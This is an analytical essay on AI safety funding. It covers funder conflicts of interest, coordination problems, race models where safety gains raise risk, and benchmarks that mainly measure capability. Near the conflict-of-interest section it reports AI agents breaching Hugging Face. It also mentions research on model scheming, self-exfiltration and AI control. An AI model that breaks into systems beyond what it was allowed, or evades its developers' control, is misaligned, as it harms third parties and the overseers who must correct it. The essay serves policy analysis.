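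Large new organisations can take big sums and give inexperienced researchers a structure to work in. They can also negotiate with cloud companies and hire professional managers from other industries. But each one needs a few excellent leaders, who probably already run something else. Forty-three grants the size of Resolution's would use up the 2028 target, and the field seems unlikely to have 43 suitable founding teams. If a handful of organisations received most of the money, a mistaken research plan at one of them would also waste much more of it.

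Automated research, in which AI systems plan and run experiments, is the only one of these remedies that could eliminate the shortage of people, because money would pay for computing that does the research. An experienced researcher supervising many AI agents could use a far larger budget than one supervising two students. For problems where a computer can check the answer, automation might let the field absorb more money well before 2033.

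Automation would help less with problems where checking the work is the hard part. If researchers use a model to study whether similar models are trustworthy, they need a way to judge its work without trusting it, and that still takes experienced people's time. Capability researchers can use the same systems, so automation could speed up safety research without improving its position relative to the technology it is meant to make safe.

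Grants for training and management would have to start now to matter in 2028, while large spending on automated research makes more sense once there are better ways to check it. Whether prizes are worthwhile depends on the problem. A donor who doesn't know which approach will work could reasonably fund some of each and keep the rest in reserve, as long as that money is moved out of AI shares.

### Can groups that live on AI wealth judge AI companies?

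Critics of this funding worry that people are unlikely to criticize the source of their income. The conflict is clearest at the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, owns about a quarter of the company and now also pays for research on AI risks. Anthropic's founders could give shares away without losing control of the company. According to Sataua, a special share gives them together 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still have a say in how those votes are cast.

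These sums create a larger conflict of interest than an ordinary corporate donation would. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, the three Anthropic pools would lose about $2.5 billion, more than philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. Even if no donor threatens anyone, an evaluator may soften a conclusion because colleagues depend on the same money, or a funder may never get round to supporting work on certain questions, and neither would show up in grant records.

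Coefficient Giving has a less direct interest in Anthropic. Its donor Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, as Pollard reports. That answers the charge that they could get richer from favourable research, but an institutional interest remains, because a nonprofit that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when they rise. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether its money will go to AI safety grants.

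Berger has also said, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". If other funders grow, a group that loses one donor's support can find another. But Coefficient Giving still supplies most of the philanthropic money, and most of the new money that might reduce its share comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Having ten donors who all own AI shares would make the field less dependent on each donor, but hardly less dependent on the industry.

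In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the incident for OpenAI. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). With that money, Redwood did not need OpenAI's business to survive, so it was in a better position than a consultant who lives on fees from the companies under review.

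Redwood still had possible reasons for bias in both directions. It might be lenient with OpenAI in order to be invited back, or harsh because its funder's main donors had a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. The investigation shows that a group with this kind of funding can do such work for a leading developer. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if Redwood found something seriously damaging to Anthropic. The most useful evidence would be a record of whether groups that published such findings kept their grants.

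Donors could weaken the link by selling their shares before giving and making their gifts irrevocable. At a 5% annual payout, an endowment of $720 million in ordinary investments would provide $36 million a year, as much as Redwood's grant. That is about 0.3% of the Anthropic pools. An institute with such an endowment could criticise any company without risking its budget. It could also go on doing poor work for decades, because no funder could stop it.

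## Does lack of coordination waste money and effort?

Uncoordinated funding of AI safety probably wastes some money, but most of the evidence is indirect. Several researchers have measured how much attention different topics get and found large gaps. None of them checked how often two grants pay for the same work, and the best description of funders waiting for one another comes from outside AI safety. The clearest case of misallocated safety money dates from 2024, when one foundation supplied most of the field's philanthropy, so having too many separate funders is very unlikely to have caused it.

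### Duplicated projects

A second grant is a wasteful duplicate if it funds the same work as the first and adds nothing, not even a useful check on it. To find such duplicates, someone would have to compare individual funded projects. The available studies instead sort papers by topic, which can reveal crowded topics but not whether projects duplicate each other.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts about 800 links by research agenda, and a few agendas have many more outputs than others. It lists 57 outputs for red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to find failures, and 44 for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts. It lists only three for tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and five for systems with quantitative safety guarantees. These counts are rough, because the reviewers spent about two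 hours on each entry and used only public work. A reader also found that the three titles listed under one agenda seemed to have been invented by a language model.

Fifty-seven red-teaming outputs need not be wasteful, because every new model needs testing. Forty-four outputs on a single interpretability technique look more like researchers following a fashion, but the count doesn't show how many repeated one another.

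Duplication is most likely where work is secret. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that funders who ignore what companies are doing may pay for the same research again. Companies have reasons to hide some of their work, since publishing a safety method can help competitors build better products or help attackers get around it. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* mentions personal contacts among safety researchers at Google DeepMind who report more difficulty getting permission to publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also found surprisingly little co-authorship between five AI companies and six American universities. An academic could plausibly spend a year on a method that a company has already tried and dropped, though none of these works documents a case.

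Some overlap is worth funding. Suppose any one team has a 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that three independent teams all fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. If all three rely on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 20%, and the second and third grants do nothing to raise it.

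Each extra team adds less to the chance of solving the problem. The first adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third about 13. If the third team could instead have a 20% chance of solving a problem that nobody is working on, the crowded problem would need to be worth about 1.6 times as much to justify keeping the team there.

Central direction can remove the teams' independence along with the overlap in their work. A director who tells all three teams to use the most promising method lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 49% back to 20%, unless the director's choice is much better than theirs. Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders should deliberately make different bets from the companies.

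### What do experts think deserves more work?

Neglect is easier to measure than duplication, but measuring it requires someone to judge which topics deserve attention. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to do this. Between December 2024 and March 2025, respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the topics in them for importance and tractability, each from 1 to 5. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two average ratings to score each topic's "promise" out of 25.

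| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
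| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. The survey's summary counts eight important topics that they thought too big for that budget, while its detailed results list nine:

- controlling access to models
- securing the supply chain
- understanding how language models reason
- stopping a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems
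- protecting model weights (the numbers that training produces)
- isolating the computers that models run on
- detecting tampered models or data
- getting models to reveal what they know
- training new models to imitate a person helped by copies of an older one

Controlling access had the widest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). Understanding how models reason is also among the 15 most promising topics, because its perfect importance score made up for a tractability score of 3.5.

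The ranking could easily change because it is based on few ratings. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and report a response rate of 10.6%, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3%. The average topic received about five ratings, and 29 of the 105 topics received too few to rank. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, which would have dropped to sixth place if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. The results are more reliable for monitoring agents, which received nine ratings, and for uncovering hidden abilities, which received 16. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, but nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous.

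O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous abilities are short of money, but the ratings alone can't establish that because the survey didn't cover how much money each topic already receives. Giving each of the 15 most promising topics $10 million over two years would cost $75 million a year, less than a sixth of what philanthropists gave in 2025. The field could afford the whole list, and comparing the list with actual grants would show whether funders are paying for it.

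### Which topics do companies neglect, and why?

Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of training models on human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety testing for 11%. Only two papers were about systems that are safe by design, and only one paper was about "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. None was mainly about risks from interacting AI systems, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

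Company incentives explain much of this pattern. Companies study human feedback and neglect safe-by-design systems, which fits Trout's distinction between incremental and exploratory research. Research on model organisms does little for sales and may alarm the public, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory is easier to sue for negligence. If several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to study the problem. A shared list of projects would not change these incentives, but other funders could use it to see where to step in.

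Other funders paid for work on some of these topics without a common plan. Britain's ARIA funded work on systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Redwood Research developed control methods with philanthropic money, and O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute later endorsed the approach. For 2025, the *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs on control and 24 on aligning several AI systems at once, so researchers are now working on these topics. But the counts cover the whole field, so they don't show that the companies changed course.

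In a newer and broader mapping, Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among the 9,439 generative AI papers that the five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses or effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered behavioural effects, and none studied addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

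Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and, more controversially, a preoccupation with existential risk. Companies have records of how people use their products, but outside researchers rarely see these records, which could expose the companies to lawsuits. The 4% figure is probably too low, because it comes from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which miss papers with different wording. *Brainrot* (2026) also used a keyword search, of technical documents that leading American and Chinese developers published from 2022 to 2025. It argues that addiction and deskilling, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI, are overlooked.

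A topic's share of research can also fall even when the number of papers on it doesn't. In the conference papers that Silva counted, agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 1% in 2025, while robustness, defence and related work rose from 18% to 60%. But the yearly number of safety papers grew so much that agent foundations went from about six papers to somewhere between six and 19. Hardly any of the overall growth was in agent foundations.

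The lack of work on agent foundations may reflect either neglect or good judgement. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading advocate of agent foundations, moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce results in time. That decision saved funders money if the institute was right, but set the research back several years if it was wrong.

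The lists of neglected topics also differ because their compilers value different things. Strauss and colleagues want more research on products in everyday use. Silva objects that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none makes it central. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field to find high-priority projects, considers policy advocacy much more neglected than technical research. A funder could reasonably read all of these lists without changing what it funds. A common plan wouldn't resolve these disagreements and might impose one side's priorities on everyone.

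### Funders who wait for each other

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a problem the charity evaluator faced in 2014. In its example, two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to do so, they have a reason to give their money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans. *Philanthropic coordination* describes a worse outcome, in which each donor assumes the other will fund their shared favourite and gives to a second choice instead, leaving the favourite unfunded.

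For example, funders A and B each have $1 million, and a project to monitor AI agents can use exactly $1 million. Both funders value the project at 10. Each also has a second choice, which it values at 6 and the other funder values at 0. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff.

| | B funds monitoring | B funds its second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds monitoring** | 10, 10 | 10, 16 |
| **A funds its second choice** | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

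If A is sure that B will pay for monitoring, A does better with its second choice, for a total of 16. If A is sure that B won't, A does better by paying for monitoring, since 10 is more than 6. Both want the monitoring to happen, but each would rather the other paid for it.

If the two funders can't communicate and neither has a reason to go first, then in the stable pattern each funds monitoring with 40% probability. Both pay 16% of the time, and half of their combined money is useless. 36% of the time, neither pays and their shared favourite gets nothing. Each funder's average payoff is 10. If they split the cost of monitoring and gave the rest to their second choices, each would get 13, as long as those projects could make proportionate use of half the money. Open Philanthropy (2016) discussed this kind of splitting with the economist S. Nageeb Ali as a way for a large funder to avoid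 discouraging small donors.

GiveWell was writing from experience, so donors do hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. The claim that AI safety funders do the same is only an inference, because grant databases may show when a funder paid but not how long it waited for others to step in.

In one case, however, SFF filled part of a funding gap instead of waiting. It had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in a 2024 round but gave more than $19 million, because other money had become scarce for many good applicants.

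### Dependence on one funder

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave through Open Philanthropy and supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Money had become scarce because, by 2024, the foundation had stopped supporting several kinds of work and gave little or nothing to some others. These included most work on agent foundations and many think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear to be under American influence. Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, faced a major shortfall.

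Someone who recommended grants in that SFF round estimated that the affected groups had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups. If so, moving a dollar from the weakest project Good Ventures supported to the best one left unfunded would have achieved 1.5 to 3 times as much. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of waste in AI safety philanthropy, though it rests on one well-placed person's guess.

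However, the dominance of one funder does not fit well with the claim that lack of coordination wastes money and effort. A funder with most of the money can easily avoid duplication and has few others to wait for. The problem was that the kinds of work it chose not to fund generally went unfunded. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares this position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer.

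Since then, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has opened its funds to outside donors. Its share of the philanthropic money on Manifund's list should fall from 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026 if every funder gives as much as expected. Moskovitz also contributed to SFF's 2026 round, so a second set of evaluators helps decide where some of his money goes. A group that one funder rejects now has more places to apply, but each new funder needs experienced grantmakers, who are scarce. The totals don't show how much of the new money has reached the kinds of work that Good Ventures dropped.

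### Projects that most funders would refuse

Having more funders increases the chance that one of them will pay for something harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everybody. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

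In their model, everyone wants the best for everyone, and nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each funder's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each funder then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. With *N* independent funders, the probability that at least one pays is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four funders and about 89% for 13, the number on Manifund's list.

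The rule for making decisions matters as much as the number of funders. With the same assumptions, five funders would get these results.

| Who must approve | Good project (value +1) goes ahead | Harmful project (value −1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder acting as the only source of money | 84% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 99.99% | 58% |
| A majority of five | 97% | 3% |
| All five | 42% | 0.01% |

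A sole funder misses about one good project in six. The events of 2024 exposed this weakness. Five funders acting independently miss almost no good projects, but they fund more than half of the harmful ones. If the funders must all agree, one who is wrongly pessimistic can block a good project.

Funders who can't consult one another can still be more cautious. If the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should fund a project only when it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54. With four funders, the threshold rises to 1.

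The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting alone usually does more good than harm. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is persuasive if most proposals are good. Suppose nine in ten are worth +1 and one in ten is worth −1. Majority voting among the five funders then averages 0.87 per proposal, compared with 0.84 when each acts alone, and the time and money spent on meetings could easily outweigh the difference. Voting is much more valuable if a bad project could do far more harm than a good one does good.

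The model also assumes that funders make independent mistakes. Safety funders who consult the same advisers and read the same forums will often make the same mistakes. In that case, the chance that 13 funders let a harmful project through is below 89%, but a majority vote also gives less protection.

It is unclear whether the curse has affected AI safety philanthropy, because grant lists show who funded a project but not who refused to fund it because they thought it was harmful. Even popular work can raise this concern. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked topic, might help developers advance those abilities enough to offset its benefits for safety. If 12 funders turned down such a project for that reason and a thirteenth paid for it, the thirteenth might have made the mistake that the model predicts or might have been the only one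 to judge the project correctly.

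## Can more safety research raise the danger when developers compete?

More safety research can raise the danger in theory, but nobody has shown that this has happened in AI. In some models of a race, developers respond to a better safety method by taking so much more risk that a disaster becomes as likely as before, or more likely. This can only happen if they were going slower out of caution. A developer already moving as fast as it can is unable to speed up in response, so the same method makes it safer. There is stronger evidence that some safety methods make AI more useful and that some safety tests mainly measure general ability, but neither finding shows that total risk has gone up.

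### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

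A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *μ* is high, ability matters more than recklessness, so a skilled team can win without skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

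*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

(If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose complete safety.) The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The chances of disaster with *μ* = 2 are as follows.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
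| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it loses little by making its own AI riskier. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

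Knowing about capabilities can also add to the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Published tests of what each company's AI systems can do might therefore make a race more dangerous. But the model doesn't cover tests of how dangerous those systems are. Also, when *μ* and *e* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

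### Adding better safety methods to the race

Armstrong and colleagues don't include the quality of safety methods in their model. Two ways of adding it give opposite answers about whether more safety research raises the danger.

A method could halve how much precautions slow teams down. A team's score would then be *c* − *s*/2. Only the order of the scores matters, so this has the same effect as doubling every team's capability, and therefore *μ*. A higher *μ* always lowers the risk. With two teams, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

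A method could instead lower the probability that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster, from 1 to *q*. The winner's AI then works with probability *P* = 1 − *q*(1 − *s*), and teams stop cutting safety when *eP*/*μ* = *q*/*n*, which gives *P* = *qμ*/(*en*). When *q* falls, *P* falls too, because the precautions teams drop add more risk than the method removes. Once teams have no precautions left to drop, the probability of disaster is *q*. The table uses two teams and sets *e* and *μ* to 1.

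| Chance of disaster with no precautions (*q*) | Safety that teams choose (*s*) | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no new method) | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |

In this example, a method has to more than halve the danger of complete carelessness before it helps at all. Some methods mostly make precautions easier to take, such as a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions without slowing it down. Others, such as a way to limit the damage from a badly tested model, mostly make carelessness less deadly. Many real methods probably do some of both.

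### When do developers spend a safety gain on performance?

*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, describes a model of this problem built by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Allan Dafoe and two co-authors. In the model, a company can make its AI perform better by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance. The company can then keep performance the same and lower its risk, or use some or all of the gain to outperform its rivals. If every company does the latter, their systems may be as risky as before.

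The effect depends on how far companies are from the highest performance they can practically reach. Companies that care little about safety are already near that limit, so a safety gain mostly makes them safer. Fairly cautious companies have more room to raise performance. For them, small safety gains may achieve nothing, and total safety rises only once the gains are large enough to take them to the limit.

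Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk very unlikely in practice. In the model, risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The safety gain can be entirely lost under less restrictive assumptions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives more weight to the possibility of a net increase in danger. It models two states that can deploy a risky technology, deploy a safer but weaker version, or wait until they know more. When neither state is using the riskiest version, efforts to make it safer are "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". A small improvement may make that version just safe enough for one state to deploy, which pressures the other to take more risk. Past a certain point, further safety improvements always help. That point comes sooner between bitter enemies,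 because they were already willing to take big risks.

The two models may give different results partly because states in the second choose among a few versions of the technology, so a small improvement can cause a big jump in risk. AI companies make both kinds of choice, since they can adjust the amount of testing gradually, but a decision to release an AI system is closer to all or nothing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, firms spend a larger share on speed when there are more of them. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A safety grant to a developer could have much the same effect as general funding, because the developer can move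 its own money from safety to speed.

### An illustration with one developer

Risk compensation doesn't require a rival, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *Notes on risk compensation*. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer chooses a pace *x* and gains *Bx* from it. An accident happens with probability *x*²/*k*, where *k* is the quality of safety methods, and costs the developer *D*. Its expected payoff is

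*Bx* − *Dx*²/*k*

A slightly faster pace adds *B* to the benefit and 2*Dx*/*k* to the expected loss, per unit of pace. The best pace is *x* = *Bk*/(2*D*), where the two are equal. At that pace, the chance of an accident is *B*²*k*/(4*D*²). This chance rises with *k*, so in this model better safety methods lead to more accidents.

With *B* = 2, *D* = 10 and *k* = 1, the best pace is 0.1 and the chance of an accident is 1%. If better methods double *k* to 2, the best pace rises to 0.2 and the chance of an accident rises to 2%. Had the pace stayed at 0.1, the chance would have fallen to 0.5%. Competition could increase the risk further by raising *B*, since speed is worth more when rivals are close. If *B* were 3, the same improvement in methods would raise the chance of an accident from 2.25% to 4.5%.

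The result depends on the assumption that each increase in pace is worth as much as the one before. The next table shows what happens when that assumption changes or the pace is limited. In every row, the developer starts with a pace of 0.1 and a 1% chance of an accident, and *k* then doubles.

| Benefit from pace | New pace | New chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.2 ln *x*, plus a constant | 0.14 | 1% |
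| A constant minus 0.02/*x* | 0.13 | 0.8% |
| 2*x*, but pace can't exceed 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| 2*x*, with pace fixed at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

With the logarithmic benefit, the developer speeds up just enough to cancel the safety gain. If the benefit levels off faster, some of the safety gain remains. A chip shortage or an enforced agreement could limit the pace. A looser limit still helps eventually. If the pace can't exceed 0.2, the chance of an accident first rises from 1% to 2%, then falls to 1% when *k* reaches 4 and to 0.5% when *k* reaches 8.

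More accidents don't always leave people worse off. If the developer bears the whole loss, the better method raises its expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.2 after subtracting losses from accidents. But if an accident also causes other people a loss of 90, the expected payoff for everyone combined falls from −0.8 to −1.6. Risk compensation is therefore most worrying for disasters that mainly hurt outsiders, which developers also have too little reason to prevent.

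Trammell's own model has a similar condition. In it, a laboratory weighs the benefit of more capable AI against the chance of a catastrophe. Better safety methods can lower the chance of survival if the laboratory considers life without AI better than the catastrophe, which is surely the more common view, but leave it unchanged if the laboratory considers the two equally bad. Both results assume that the benefits of capability have no upper limit. If there is a limit and the laboratory is near it, safety work raises the chance of survival.

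### Has anyone observed this?

Nobody seems to have measured risk compensation among AI developers. Trammell looks at other fields and finds mixed evidence. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset new safety features by driving more dangerously, but many later studies in other areas found little or no compensation. The evidence of compensation is stronger in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race, rather than save a few minutes as it does in ordinary driving.

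Aviation shows both effects. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying became common, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight. A study that ends too early would miss compensation, which Trammell warns may take years to appear because people need time to notice that something has become safer.

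Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people in two-player races. In each round, a safe move advanced a player 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Strong risk compensation would have led players facing the 60% maximum to make more unsafe moves than those facing 90%, but the planned comparison found practically no difference.

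The rival's behavior mattered more. A player's odds of making an unsafe move rose by more than 80% after the rival made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Both patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the predictions failed, so they need to be replicated. The players were not AI developers, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Still, the experiment is better evidence that rivalry drives recklessness than that safer technology does.

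Developers may not be holding back much today, which is a bigger reason to doubt strong compensation in AI. One commenter on Trammell's essay argued that they are close to "full steam ahead", in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought there was a good chance this would change. If developers do slow down because they fear an accident, a method that eases that fear could lead them to speed up again. A limit that developers can't relax on their own judgement would prevent this.

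### Methods that also raise capability

A safety method can also speed up AI development directly, by making the technology work better. The main example is training on human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers), which also made chatbots better products. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the method as central to the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

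The method may have increased risk in two ways. Better products bring in users and investment, which pay for more capability research. Trammell suggests that more reliable models may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable systems than they otherwise would have. Both effects are hard to measure, because nobody knows how soon companies would have found another way to make chatbots useful.

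*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If so, human feedback improved the usefulness of existing models more than their underlying abilities. But the same research makes the safety benefit look weaker, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous ability in place, and an unfamiliar kind of attack may bring it out.

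The overlap with usefulness helps because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that has little downside for them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a precaution is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a related result with a race model, in which developers stay careful even when their rivals are close if safety reduces performance only slightly, but bringing rivals closer together encourages them to cut corners if safety reduces performance a lot.

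A newer example is the training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A model may turn away harmless requests if it refuses too readily, or reveal dangerous details if it tries too hard to help. The method penalises dangerous detail according to how serious the risk is, and rewards the model for offering safe help. A company that uses it gives up less usefulness for the same caution, but might also feel able to release a more capable model, so the two arguments can apply to the same method.

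Funders could try to avoid spillovers by choosing projects that do little for capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. But these correlations describe test scores across many models and don't show whether a particular project will help someone build a stronger model. A strict threshold could also exclude the methods that developers are most willing to use.

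### Are safety tests measuring safety?

Those correlations come from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) mostly measure general ability. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

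| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
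| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Researchers use QuALITY to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The first four tests correlated more closely with general ability than ordinary capability benchmarks usually do with one another (67.5% on average). A company could therefore raise its scores on these tests by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported a bias score as a safety result, although the score had a 77% correlation with capability and the test's creators had meant the test only as a check on question answering.

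A safety score can be useful even when it correlates highly with general ability. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for someone who asks it about medicine, even if the improvement came from general ability. A correlation across models also can't show whether a company meant to mislead anyone. But a regulator who wants to know whether a company has made a special effort on safety learns little from a score that rises with every larger model.

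Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 newer models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' main scores on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. But the share of harmless records they correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16 with scores on the same test. Always answering "unsafe" earned a main score of 0.69, which is more than five of the 21 models with usable results scored, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

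The study also found that small samples can give misleading results. The correlation for harmless records fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks disappeared when the number of models rose from seven to 18. Ren and colleagues used more models than that, but their exact percentages could still change with a different selection.

Other recent evidence suggests that scores on tests of behaviour can be fairly independent of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models were to act dangerously and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than one would expect from greater capability alone. At least some safety work therefore improves safety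 in ways that ordinary progress in capability wouldn't.

None of these studies tracked what regulators, customers or developers did after seeing the scores. They show that a company could easily safety-wash, but not that safety-washing has made anyone less careful.

### False reassurance

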